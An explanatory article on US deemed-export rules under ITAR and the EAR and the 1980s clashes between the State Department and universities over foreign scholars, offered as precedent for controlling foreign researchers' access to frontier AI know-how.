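# Foreign researchers, deemed exports and access to frontier AI know-how

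## How sharing information inside the United States can count as an export

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or information go to another country. US controls can also apply to information shared inside the United States. When an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled design to a colleague on a student visa, the law can treat the explanation as an export to the colleague's country, and the engineer may need a licence first. Officials call this a "deemed export".

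Two separate bodies of law can treat sharing information inside the United States as an export. The State Department administers the first, which covers weapons and rests on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA). The Commerce Department administers the second, which covers "dual-use" goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The phrase "deemed export" comes from the Commerce Department's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Officials who wrote to American universities about visiting scholars in 1981 cited both the arms statute and the dual-use statute. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic rested on the dual-use law. The AECA is therefore a precedent for AI rather than the law the government has applied to it.

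### Weapons: the Arms Export Control Act

Section 38 of the Act authorises the President to control the import and export of "defense articles and defense services" and to designate what those are. The designated items make up the US Munitions List. Exporting anything on the list requires a licence, except when a government agency does so on official business or the regulations allow an exception.

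Those regulations are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under their general provisions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022, in a note to *Access Information*), the President has delegated the power to the Secretary of State, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls exercises it day to day. The State Department decides what goes on the list, with the Defense Department's concurrence, and can add a new item if it gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A buyer's peaceful intentions are not enough on their own to take an item off.

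The list covers information as well as hardware. ITAR calls this information "technical data". *Technical data*, the current definition in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), covers information "required for" designing, making, operating, repairing, testing or modifying a defence article, along with directly related software. It excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain and general descriptions of what a system does. For example, it covers the working drawings for a particular missile's nozzle but not a lecture on why rockets have nozzles.

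The emphasis on information grew in the 1970s, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, an appendix to a 1982 National Academies report. (Wallerstein cautioned that he had not been able to check every event in detail.) A Defense Science Board task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that the government should focus on protecting design and manufacturing know-how rather than products, except for technologies of direct military value to an adversary. Officials also began to restrict technical data about listed weapons, and to count as an export what Americans disclosed to foreign nationals at plant visits, briefings and symposia inside the country. By February 1980 they were treating academic meetings the same way. The government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export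 licence before it admitted scientists from the Communist bloc to a conference on bubble memory, an early form of computer storage.

### Dual-use technology: the Commerce Department's rules

The civilian track is slightly older. Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949 with the Soviet bloc in mind, then replaced it in 1969 and again in 1979. The 1979 Act later lapsed. Hardy (2004) explains in *Export Controls and Universities* that President Bush kept the regulations in force from August 2001 by declaring a national emergency over the lapse, and renewed the declaration every year. Congress gave the rules a new legal basis in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act.

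That Act put the deemed export into statute. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines "export" to include the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and "technology" to include information "in tangible or intangible form" necessary to develop, produce or use an item. While Section 38 of the AECA authorises control of exports in general terms, the State Department's regulations extend the word to a conversation in the United States.

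The two statutes also treat economic harm differently. In the 2018 Act, Congress declared it US policy to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Under section 38 of the AECA, officials deciding on a licence must consider whether the export would contribute to an arms race, support terrorism, help spread weapons of mass destruction, make conflict more likely or harm arms control agreements, but the list does not include damage to American research or industry.

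Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR and the Commerce Control List, whose ten categories run from nuclear materials to propulsion and include computers. The regulations cover much more than the items on the list. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. This usually has no consequence, because a licence is needed only where another part of the rules requires one for the particular item or activity. Working out whether a licence is needed is laborious. Hardy, writing for an association of research universities, called these determinations "not transparent" and described having to work down through the list to find the entry for a specific commodity.

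Items under the exclusive control of the State Department are outside the EAR, so an object normally falls under one set of rules at a time, though the government can move it to the other. In July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US shifts most firearm suppressors from ITAR to EAR control* (2026), the State and Commerce Departments published parallel rules that transferred most firearm sound suppressors to Commerce. The State Department (2026) set November 20 as its rule's effective date. The transfer left the suppressors themselves unchanged but changed which office licenses them and which law governs what a manufacturer may explain to a foreign employee.

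ITAR and the EAR can differ greatly in what they let people explain. The University of Minnesota's *Export Controls* guidance tells staff that ITAR technical data includes instructions for operating and maintaining a weapon, while EAR technology is mostly know-how about designing and making a listed item, with rare exceptions for some military and satellite systems. Part of the reason is that the EAR, in the version Hardy quotes, defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, which suggests that information about operation alone is not enough to trigger control. In 2004, Commerce was considering whether to change "and" to "or", so that information about any one of these activities could be enough. Minnesota's guidance still treats plain instructions for use or repair as generally outside the rule.

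### Foreign persons and releases

Both tracks depend on whether the listener is a "foreign person". For individuals, that means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green card holder) or a "protected individual", a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. Birthplace does not decide this, so a scientist born in Tehran who holds a green card is not a foreign person, while one born in London who works in Boston on a temporary visa is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include students, scholars, researchers, tourists, diplomats and airline crew among the foreign nationals subject to the rule. The State and Commerce rules differ on which country the export goes to when the person has held more than one nationality.

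The wording of the State Department's rule has become closer to Commerce's. In 1992, according to EPIC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* page, the ITAR definition of export included disclosing technical data to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad". The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* rule of June 2016 brought the definition closer to the EAR's and created a separate definition of "release". The ITAR text that came into force in September 2022 includes the words "a deemed export". Some university guidance is out of date, including the University of Pittsburgh's *Key Issues in University Research*, which still describes the phrase as existing only in the EAR.

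Under both sets of rules, a release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item or through a spoken or written exchange. Inspection counts only if it "reveals" the controlled information, so a visitor who walks past a sealed machine and learns nothing about its design has not received an export. Pittsburgh's list of everyday occasions for a release includes a demonstration, a telephone call, a laboratory visit, a design review, a conference talk and the posting of non-public data on an internal network.

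Giving someone a password or decryption key to controlled data can require the same authorisation as giving them the data. Neither department treats a person as having received the data if they can reach only a properly encrypted copy and have no means to decrypt it. The Commerce definition of a deemed export covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. A foreign colleague in the next office may therefore receive the compiled program even when showing them the source code would need a licence. The ITAR definition of technical data has no such gap, since it includes software directly related to a defence article.

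Hands-on training can also be a release if the trainer conveys controlled information. The ITAR treat the training itself as a "defence service" when it helps a foreign person to design, build, repair or use a defence article. A technician may therefore need State Department approval to train a foreign visitor on a listed instrument.

### One release, step by step

Suppose that, for a joint project, a company gives a professor in confidence the unpublished design of an image intensifier tube, the component in night-vision goggles that amplifies faint light. A scholar visiting on a temporary visa asks what makes the tube so sensitive, and the professor shows the drawings on a screen.

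Whether this is an export depends first on the tube. Hardy gives image intensifier tubes with certain characteristics as one example of an entry on the Commerce Control List, but a tube designed specially for a weapon might belong on the Munitions List instead. If the professor can't tell which list applies, the university can ask the State Department for a ruling through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction.

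The rules also cover only certain kinds of information, which include these drawings because a manufacturer would need them to produce the tube. The drawings would be exempt if they had already been published or had come out of research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, but they don't qualify because the company demands confidentiality.

The visitor is a foreign person because they have no green card, US citizenship or protected status. Looking at the screen reveals the design to them, and this counts as an export to their country even though no paper or file has left the room. The definition does not require the visitor to copy the drawings, remember them accurately or return home.

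The professor may have broken the law, depending on which list covers the tube. If it is on the Commerce list, whether a licence is needed depends on the tube's classification and the visitor's country. If it is on the Munitions List, the default is stricter. Under the eCFR, oral, visual or documentary disclosure of technical data to a foreign person, by any means of communication, requires a licence unless the regulations expressly exempt it.

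The professor and the university have to do all of this before the drawings are shown, since no customs officer checks what goes on the screen. Someone on campus must know what is on the control lists, find out the immigration status of everyone in the room, and either get a licence or withhold the information from anyone whose access requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page names universities among the typical users of deemed export licences, along with high-technology research institutions and the computer sector.

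### Frontier AI know-how

"Frontier AI know-how" is a convenient name for several things that a government might want companies training the most capable AI models to keep from foreign staff. The model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The source code includes the programs that train a model and those that serve it to users. Training methods are the choices that the code alone may not explain, such as which data to use, in what order, and what to do when a large training run becomes unstable. The term also covers unpublished results, including failed experiments, which can save a competitor months. Finally, it includes the skill of the staff, much of which nobody has written down.

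An employer can control access to some of these parts more easily than others. Weights are files, and a company can restrict who opens them. Methods and results come up in meetings, chat messages and code reviews, which are comparable to the professor's screen. These methods and results resemble the manufacturing "recipes" in microelectronics that, according to Wallerstein, worried officials in the 1970s, when basic physics and industrial production were happening side by side.

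Skill is the hardest to classify, and the regulations have not treated it consistently. The ITAR of 1992 excluded from the definition of export "mere travel" abroad by a person whose knowledge included technical data. The EAR that Hardy described in 2004, however, counted the use abroad of personal knowledge or experience acquired in the United States as a form of release. The current EAR definition of release no longer lists such use. An expert who explains a controlled method to a foreign colleague still makes a release under the current rules, but it is much less clear when an employer has "released" the expertise that a foreign researcher builds up by doing the work.

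The controlled tube design may be one confidential project among many open ones at a university, whereas much of the valuable work at a frontier AI company is unpublished, and foreign researchers may be among those producing it. Which burdens of enforcing such a rule on campuses would recur in AI laboratories?

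## What the government asked of universities in 1981 and 1982, and how they answered

As the presidents of five leading universities remembered it, officials had not applied the export rules to ordinary university teaching and research before 1980. But a Commerce Department consultant told the magazine Physics Today in 1981 that in the 1950s, scientists writing to colleagues abroad had to stamp the envelope to declare that the contents needed no export licence.

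When officials took up the rules again, they did so mostly in letters to professors hosting visitors from China or the Soviet bloc. The officials asked these professors to keep certain work out of the visitors' sight, and sometimes to report on what the visitors were doing. The universities disputed how much of their everyday work the export laws covered and whether enforcing those laws was their job.

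### From conferences to campuses

The first case was the bubble-memory conference of February 1980. After the government told the American Vacuum Society that it needed a licence, the society had to "disinvite" several scientists from the Soviet bloc. Chinese participants signed "letters of assurance" that they would not divulge what they learned, according to *Restriction of scholarly freedom on university campuses*, a January 1982 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor. That same month, Wallerstein recounts, the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who planned to attend a much larger meeting on fusion research.

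John Vossen, a past president of the society, objected that the rules made meeting organisers responsible for what speakers said. He told Physics Today that the meetings would "just dry up" if scientific societies had to "act as cops and censors".

In the autumn the Commerce Department contacted Cornell, whose electrical engineering department was expecting a visitor from Eastern Europe. Commerce said the university would have to guarantee that the visitor received only information that was already public, and would need a licence before anyone discussed government- or industry-sponsored research with the visitor. Cornell decided that enforcing these conditions would be difficult, and unfair to the visitor, so it withdrew the invitation before anyone had established whether the research needed a licence.

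The next step came from the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme (VHSIC), which paid companies and universities to develop fast chips for military electronics. Congress had directed that the work be treated as sensitive enough to fall under ITAR. On December 12, 1980, the programme's director, Larry Sumney, sent all its contractors a memorandum. Most of it concerned prepublication review of papers on "process or utilization technology" rather than basic research. In the last paragraph, Sumney wrote that the rules did not generally control basic research, but that his office preferred that "only US citizens participate" in it.

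That preference is stricter than the foreign-person test in today's rules, which count a green card holder as a US person. In Wallerstein's account, the memorandum was milder and allowed in "immigrant aliens" as well as citizens. The preference would also have affected many people. The American Institute of Physics estimated that 33% of that year's first-year graduate students in physics were not US citizens.

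Sumney told Physics Today that the memorandum posed no real threat to universities, because all their VHSIC work so far was basic research. But he thought university scientists might one day have to accept limits on publishing their work for the Defense Department. He pointed out that they already handled companies' confidential information as consultants and seemed to have no trouble with it.

### The five presidents' letter

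On February 27, 1981, Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, sent the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense a joint letter from himself and the presidents of Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California. The presidents complained about the VHSIC memorandum, attempts to stop publication of unclassified results, and a Commerce Department order requiring at least one university to bar certain foreign scholars from its sponsored research because of their citizenship. The full text is in the National Academies' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982).

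The presidents then described what the government's reading of the rules would mean for any field on the control lists. A professor could not lecture with foreign students in the room, speak at a conference that foreigners attended, hire a foreign national for the laboratory or publish in the open literature. A university could not, in effect, admit foreign graduate students in those fields. The presidents said only that the government's new reading of the rules "appears to contemplate" such restrictions, not that the government had demanded all of them.

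They argued that even a university that wanted to comply would struggle, because campuses are decentralised, people come and go, and universities are "neither structured nor staffed to police the flow of legitimate visitors". They also said Sumney's distinction between basic research and fabrication techniques would not work in an engineering school, since students have to learn both, and graduates without practical experience would be of little use to American industry.

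The presidents accepted that the government could keep some research secret. If it wanted to contain VHSIC, they wrote, the only realistic way was to classify the whole programme. They thought this would be self-defeating, because most universities would not do classified work and most scientists would rather change fields. For the time being, they preferred that the Defense Department do the most sensitive parts in its own classified facilities and leave unclassified work on campuses alone. Classification at least requires the government to say in advance what is secret, whereas under the export rules, as the presidents read them, every host would have had to work that out and would have faced criminal penalties for a mistake.

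The Defense Department responded by convening a task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. The task force recommended no controls on basic research. Meanwhile, the letters to individual hosts continued.

### Qi Yulu and the University of Minnesota

US consulates in China issued 5,407 student and exchange visas in 1981, up from 1,330 in 1979, according to the National Academies' *A Relationship Restored*. In April 1981 the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote to MIT's physics department about a visiting Chinese scholar. The office asked what laboratory equipment the scholar would use, what trips were planned, and how the scholar's abilities compared with those of American students.

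The State Department said it had been sending such letters for some time. Edward Gerjuoy, who chaired the American Physical Society's public affairs panel, described a similar questionnaire in Physics Today's *Unwise export controls can hurt* that October. Physics departments had to list a Chinese student's professional trips and research problems, and any contact the student would have with the university's industrial or government contracts. Gerjuoy thought the last item showed how little the State Department knew about American laboratories, because those contracts supported most foreign graduate students in science.

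In the autumn of 1981, the State Department cited the export rules and asked Harvard and other universities to monitor visiting Chinese students, and Harvard refused, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip*, published four years later. The University of Minnesota's refusal is much better documented, because the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprinted the letters.

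**September 30, 1981.** Keith Powell II, an exchanges officer at the State Department, wrote to W. R. Franta, a professor of computer science, about Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar assigned to Franta's department. Government reviewers were worried about the loss of software technology with military uses. Powell asked for details of Qi's programme and suggested some limits in the meantime:

- no access to unpublished or classified government-funded work
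- mainly coursework, with "minimal involvement in applied research"
- no design, construction or maintenance data for particular items of computer hardware
- no source code, and no part in developing it
- access only to published software for operating system subroutines

Powell also reminded Franta to tell his office before "any visits to any industrial or research facilities". He wrote that Qi should have as full an academic programme as possible within those limits, but for a visitor interested in software it probably could not have been very full.

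On October 16, the university's president, C. Peter Magrath, answered in Franta's place. He enclosed the regents' policy on secret research and said that Chinese scholars would see no classified work at Minnesota because the university did not accept any. But unpublished government-funded work was going on all over the campus, and Powell's wording would have kept Qi from all of it. Magrath said he did not know what "minimal" meant or how to define applied research. To meet the request for notice of visits, he said, he could either confine Qi to the student union or contact the State Department several times a day. He found this ironic because the administration had promised less paperwork.

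His broader objection was that "neither our faculty nor our administrators were hired to implement government security actions". He also had a recent grievance. The State Department had used a third party to send plant samples to a Minnesota laboratory for fungal toxin testing, and nobody had told the scientist there who the client was. The results led to the allegation that the Soviets had used biological weapons in Southeast Asia, and the press then accused the scientist of secret weapons research.

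Magrath's point about classified research addressed only part of Powell's letter, because the export rules also cover unclassified information. The regents' policy was also less absolute than he made it sound. It let the university accept a contract that limited publication if the university community found the reasons compelling, and it did not apply to professors' outside consulting.

On November 16, Powell replied that Magrath had misunderstood him. He said he had not meant his first letter as a definitive statement or application of the export regulations. He had been unable to reach Franta by telephone and had hoped the letter would prompt a call, after which the department could have given more precise guidance if the rules applied. He now named, for the first time, the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act as laws that might apply. He also wrote that nationality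 mattered, so the rules might cover a Chinese student but not a Canadian in the same programme.

Powell said that the Chinese students themselves were responsible for reporting their travel, and that they learned of this duty when they collected their visas. He had changed the format of his office's letters to avoid further misunderstanding, but he still wanted the information about Qi.

On December 7, after consulting the university's lawyers, Magrath maintained his position. Powell's first letter had not indicated that Franta could ignore the request for travel notices, and Magrath considered the request unjustified. He wrote that the two export statutes were long and ambiguous, but his duty to protect scholars' privacy under federal and Minnesota law was clear. He would reconsider if the department's lawyers could point to an authority that overrode the privacy laws. Until then, Powell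 should put any request about an individual in writing and copy the president's office. Magrath wrote that it was not appropriate for faculty "to report on or control the activities of our students".

By December, Powell had more or less withdrawn his original limits, and the two men were still arguing about whether a university had to tell the government what a foreign scholar was studying. Magrath did not claim that universities were exempt from the export laws, but he asked for a specific legal authority. The published correspondence ends with that request.

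Minnesota refused a request, not an order. The letters contain no licence application, no ruling that Qi's work needed a licence and no threat of a penalty, and no court case seems to have followed. Nobody therefore tested whether showing Qi unpublished source code would have been an illegal export. A State Department spokesman later told the Wilmington *News Journal*, a Delaware newspaper, that the department had eventually learned that Qi was not doing any high-technology research.

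According to the same article, published on January 31, 1982, federal agencies had already sent forms about at least 600 Chinese scholars and expected to mail up to 6,000 more. The spokesman said the agencies were singling out the Chinese because there had been too many applicants to look closely at each one's research background. The University of Delaware had 25 Chinese scholars and had not yet received any forms, but its international student adviser was already citing the federal privacy law that Magrath had used.

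### MIT and the Soviet chemist

Soviet scientists came by a different route, through an exchange that the National Academy of Sciences ran with its Soviet counterpart and the US government paid for. The State Department attached conditions to each visitor, which the Academy passed on to the hosts, so the department could set terms before the visitor arrived.

Mikhail Gololobov, a chemist from Moscow, was to spend most of his stay at Purdue, with a possible short visit to MIT. In June 1981 the Academy told the prospective hosts that his programme must focus on fundamental research, and asked them to keep it to work already published in the open literature. It also referred them to information about the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress had by then replaced twice. In November James Jatras, of the State Department's Office of Soviet Union Affairs, added terms for MIT. It was to keep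 Gololobov away from its work on nutrition and the possible production of food supplements, from genetic engineering, and from anything the Defense Department funded.

Nevin Scrimshaw, the nutrition professor who would have been his host at MIT, called the condition "so outrageous as to be incredible" and urged a formal protest. The provost, Francis Low, wrote to the Academy's president on January 20, 1982, that MIT "could neither accept nor enforce" the restrictions. He added that the exchange programme was valuable and that he hoped the Academy could persuade the State Department to agree to terms that would let universities take part.

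### Stanford's two disputes

Stanford was involved in two cases, and the first is obscure. The Christian Science Monitor reported on January 6, 1982, that Stanford professor Bruce Lusignan was "defying the US government" with the full backing of his administration. The article does not identify a visitor or describe what officials had asked Lusignan to do. It says only that the government wanted some campuses, including Minnesota and Stanford, to deny foreigners full access to university life and even to monitor their travel.

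The second case concerned Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics engineer whom Bernard Roth, a professor of mechanical engineering, was to host. In mid-December 1981 the Academy told Stanford, Wisconsin, Ohio State and Auburn that the State Department wanted Umnov to see robotics only at the theoretical level. He was not to visit industrial sites or see any research funded by the Defense Department, classified or not. The Associated Press, in *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982), described even tighter terms, under which Umnov could see only what was already in the open literature and could not have access to control units or programming techniques. A State Department spokeswoman defended the limits by saying that the government was paying for the trip, and also cited the risk of losing technology.

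Stanford refused. Gerald Lieberman, its vice provost, wrote to the Academy that the campus was completely open and that thousands of visiting scholars each year had free access to any of its programmes. He argued that monitoring visitors, even if Stanford had the means, would "drastically disrupt the academic environment". Roth disputed the reasons for the restrictions, saying that American specialists had learned from the Russians and that robots of this kind had very little military use.

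The other hosts responded differently. An associate dean and a professor at Wisconsin said they planned to withdraw their acceptance of the visit because theirs was an "open institution". Umnov was to spend six weeks at Ohio State, but Robert McGhee there offered two or three days instead, saying he would accept restrictions only for a visit that short. Auburn stayed on the itinerary. Under growing criticism, the Academy stopped distributing the State Department's terms on January 19, the same day Low took up the Gololobov case with the Academy's president.

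Cuneo (1982) reported in *CIA Recruits More, Prof Says* that the State Department ordered the Academy to cancel Umnov's visit after Stanford's refusal. By the end of February the department had offered new terms. Senger reported in *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist* that Umnov could now see research "intended to result in openly available documents" or meant for lectures and seminars. He still could not visit industry. Lieberman accepted the terms and said that Stanford would treat Umnov like any other foreign visitor.

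The first terms distinguished between Stanford's projects by who paid for them and how close they came to a working machine, so somebody would have had to keep Umnov away from particular projects. The February terms depended only on whether the results were meant for publication. At Stanford they nearly always were, so the university could agree to the new terms because it had almost nothing to police. A presidential directive of 1985 put a similar test at the centre of federal policy.

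However, Umnov did not come. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reports that the State Department "seemingly relented but then refused to issue Umnov a visa". Wallerstein, also in 1982, concluded that the two sides had never found an acceptable compromise. Both accounts can be right if the terms that satisfied Stanford did not satisfy everyone in Washington.

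### John McCarthy's dissent

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disagreed with Lieberman. He had worked with Soviet colleagues since the 1960s, and he thought the university was making up facts to suit its position. He set out his reasons in notes filed with the Associated Press story.

McCarthy wrote that the Soviets were mostly behind the United States in robotics, with walking machines the only exception, and that Roth was wrong to play down the military uses. He called the claim that restrictions would disrupt the university "phoney". Stanford's office for foreign visitors drew up each visitor's schedule, and he suggested that it could leave a few items off and tell the leaders of some Defense Department projects. This would not stop a professor who wanted to tell a visitor everything in the coffee shop, but McCarthy thought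 it would probably satisfy the State Department and very likely achieve what the department wanted.

He also pointed out that Stanford already restricted access to information when companies paid for it. Its Center for Integrated Systems planned to give 12 corporate sponsors special access, and had spent most of a year agonising over how to do so. This counts against Lieberman's picture of a completely open campus, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a company can get an early look at results without researchers having to watch what they say to colleagues in the laboratory.

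McCarthy had experienced Soviet secrecy firsthand. In 1965, researchers from a secret institute in Moscow pretended to come from a different one in order to talk to him. A later collaboration broke down mainly because his Soviet colleague could not legally include unpublished scientific information in letters. McCarthy saw American restrictions partly as a bargaining tool. He recalled that in the 1960s the State Department had kept Soviet visitors out of Pittsburgh until the Soviets let Americans into the closed city of Novosibirsk.

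In February and March 1982 McCarthy worked these points into a *Faculty Statement on Soviet Visitors* (1982). He called Stanford's position "overly rigid" and asked the university to negotiate. He conceded that Stanford eventually published nearly everything important it did, except perhaps some skills. But he argued that the delay between discovery and publication mattered, because a Soviet laboratory that had to wait for the journal would be further behind. He wanted no limits on seminars, reports or classes, but warned that complete refusal might lead the government and industry to move research elsewhere, or lead to security restrictions by law.

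On February 1 he asked colleagues whether they could support an early draft to present to Lieberman. There is no sign that he ever issued the statement. The version dated March 13 was already partly out of date, because it still faulted Stanford for showing no willingness to negotiate, although Lieberman had accepted the revised terms about two weeks earlier.

McCarthy was probably right about short visits. McGhee, who had to plan for Umnov, thought he could manage restrictions for two or three days, and a schedule is a reasonable tool for that. But over six weeks in a laboratory, a visitor overhears conversations and borrows code, and no office plans those encounters. Qi Yulu had joined a department, so there was even less of a schedule to leave things off.

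### How the cases ended

The government's requests led to quite different results.

| University and visitor | The university's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell: Eastern European engineer, 1980 | Withdrew the invitation | No visit |
| Harvard: Chinese students, 1981 | Refused to monitor them | No reported penalty |
| Minnesota: Qi Yulu, 1981 | Refused the limits and the request for information | The State Department later said that his research was not high-technology |
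| MIT: Mikhail Gololobov, 1982 | Refused the terms | No reported agreement on an MIT visit |
| Stanford: Nikolay Umnov, 1982 | Refused the first terms, accepted softer ones | The State Department refused a visa |
| Wisconsin: Umnov, 1982 | Planned to withdraw its acceptance | No visa |
| Ohio State: Umnov, 1982 | Offered two or three days instead of six weeks | No visa |

No university in the table lost a court case or paid a fine over these visits. Those that refused the government's requests lost visitors at most, and Cornell lost its visitor even though it had refused nothing.

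Officials thought that doing nothing would be much more harmful. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote in January 1982 that the Soviets had organised "a massive, systematic effort to get advanced technology from the West". His deputy, Frank Carlucci, said that the scientists Moscow sent were often directly involved in applied military research. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress in March that the technical data rules applied to academia just as they did to industry, according to Physics Today's *How will revisions to export regulations affect research?*. But a National Academies panel found later that year that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the leakage of technology, although some Soviet-bloc visitors had strayed well outside their agreed fields.

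On the other side, scientists mostly talked about losing people and ideas. Gerjuoy noted that many foreign students stayed in the United States after their doctorates and contributed to its technology, and that Americans learned from foreign visitors as well as teaching them. He expected some universities to give up basic research near high technology as more trouble than it was worth. Something similar happened when major universities declined to join the VHSIC programme because of its limits on foreign nationals and on publication, according to a National Academy of Sciences study reported by Ackland and Atlas. Neither side put figures on these losses in the letters, so it is hard to say which had the stronger argument about them.

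The Defense Department did not need a university's cooperation when it had paid for the research. In August 1982 it stopped scientists from presenting unclassified papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, some at the last minute, because Soviet scientists were attending. Wallerstein counted more than 150 withdrawn papers out of 626, while Ackland and Atlas reported more than 90 out of about 500. A Pentagon official said the action had averted "a significant security disaster". Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts who had to withdraw two papers, said everything in them came from the open literature or his group's own experiments.

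Some officials recognised that heavy controls could do harm. Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of central intelligence, wanted scientists to cooperate voluntarily because, in his experience, government regulation was never subtle and never made the exceptions it should. Bohdan Denysyk of the Commerce Department accepted that too much control could dampen research, but when asked about the burden on universities, he said they "have to realize we don't live in a non-bureaucratic world".

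Denysyk also listed the tools that the government could use: signed promises from visitors not to pass information on, limits on visas and travel, and limits on access to selected research. Visitors would be responsible for keeping their promises and consulates would handle visas, but limits on access would require someone in the laboratory to keep track of who saw what. In January, one of McCarthy's colleagues had asked why the government was letting Umnov in at all if it did not want him to learn about the latest robotics. When the State Department refused the visa, it took the job of enforcement back from Stanford, but this also meant that Roth could not host Umnov.

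## Why most university research is exempt

A National Academy of Sciences panel, sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, studied the dispute and reported on September 30, 1982. Three years later President Reagan adopted a policy close to the panel's main recommendation. The State and Commerce Departments' rules now exempt most university research, provided the researchers are free to publish it. If a university gives up that freedom, even to satisfy a sponsor, the rules can apply to its work again.

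### The Corson panel

Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel of 19 scientists and academics. The National Academies' list of briefers includes Admiral Inman, Bohdan Denysyk of the Commerce Department, officials from the FBI and the National Security Agency, and Frank Rhodes, then Cornell's president.

Six members with the highest security clearance also met intelligence officials twice. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, reported one senior official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70% of the Soviet bloc's acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. The official attributed most of the rest to legal purchases and open publications, and said direct exchanges by scientists and students supplied "a very small percentage". The six members agreed with this assessment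 of exchanges.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence about universities than it looks. It describes who collected the technology, and the intelligence services gave assignments to some exchange visitors, so it could include technology taken from campuses. The panel had better evidence because it examined individual cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to national security. The National Academies reported that nobody had shown the panel a documented example of such a loss resulting directly from open scientific communication. Some of Defense Secretary Weinberger's staff had been telling him that a lot was flowing out of the universities. Corson answered that "there is simply no evidence for that", as Hilts (1982) reported in *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*.

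The six members were more cautious than Corson. They noted that intelligence agencies had concentrated on bigger leaks and had not looked specifically at open communication. The main exception was visitors from Communist countries, whom an interagency committee called COMEX had screened since the mid-1950s. COMEX formally reviewed about 7% of the visitors' programmes and found significant problems in about a third of those, or roughly 2% of everything it screened. It usually asked for changes to the programme and let the visit go ahead.

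So universities may have leaked little partly because the government was already screening their visitors. That weakens the panel's finding as an argument for having no controls. It does less to weaken the universities' case against policing their own laboratories, because COMEX did most of its work before a visitor arrived. But when the US government was not paying for the visit, the limits depended even more on the host's cooperation.

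Deutch and colleagues also found that some intelligence officers knew little about how research worked. These officers treated heavy use of the library as suspicious, a standard that would have implicated most American researchers too. But some academics were "totally insensitive to national security issues", and filed required reports on visitors late or not at all.

The panel worried most about know-how, meaning practical techniques for solving technical problems. It thought people learned these by working for a long time with a mentor and a research team, and rarely from a paper or a short conversation. It therefore saw the danger in a visitor's long immersion in a project, "not in casual observation of equipment or research data". The deemed export rule is much broader, because a single look at a screen can count as an export.

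The panel recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these tests:

- The field is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term, which Hilts glossed as within five years.
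- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies failed the panel's test because, although it moved fast, it had no apparent route to a major military advance. Aerodynamics was useful to an air force but also failed, because the field was mature and changing slowly. The panel's main example of work that might pass was a part of microelectronics in which campus research was merging into manufacturing.

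Even then, the panel wanted the government to classify the work or write limits into a contract. A contract could bar nationals of named countries from a government-funded project and give the funding agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript. The university would keep the right to publish and would not have to watch anyone or keep them out of buildings and classes. The panel opposed using ITAR or the EAR in this grey area of government-funded research because, with a contract, researchers would know the limits before they started. Franta, Qi Yulu's host at Minnesota, had received his instructions after Qi was assigned to his department.

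Some of the panel's reasons applied only to universities, which train students through research and had never built the access controls that other research institutions use to protect proprietary information. The panel noted that companies generally accepted restrictions under defence contracts, although industry leaders worried that stricter export controls would slow communication inside their firms.

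### Directive 189

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (National Security Decision Directive 189, September 21, 1985) put much of this into federal policy. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

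Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must control it by classifying it. The agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

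Reagan's policy was in one respect more generous to universities than the Corson panel's, since it had no grey area in which an agency could limit unclassified fundamental research by contract. But its last clause, about statutes, left room for the export laws, which the panel had wanted to keep out of the grey area. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole, and the clause is wide enough to be one. In practice, the export regulations have their own exclusions for fundamental research, which provide most of universities' protection.

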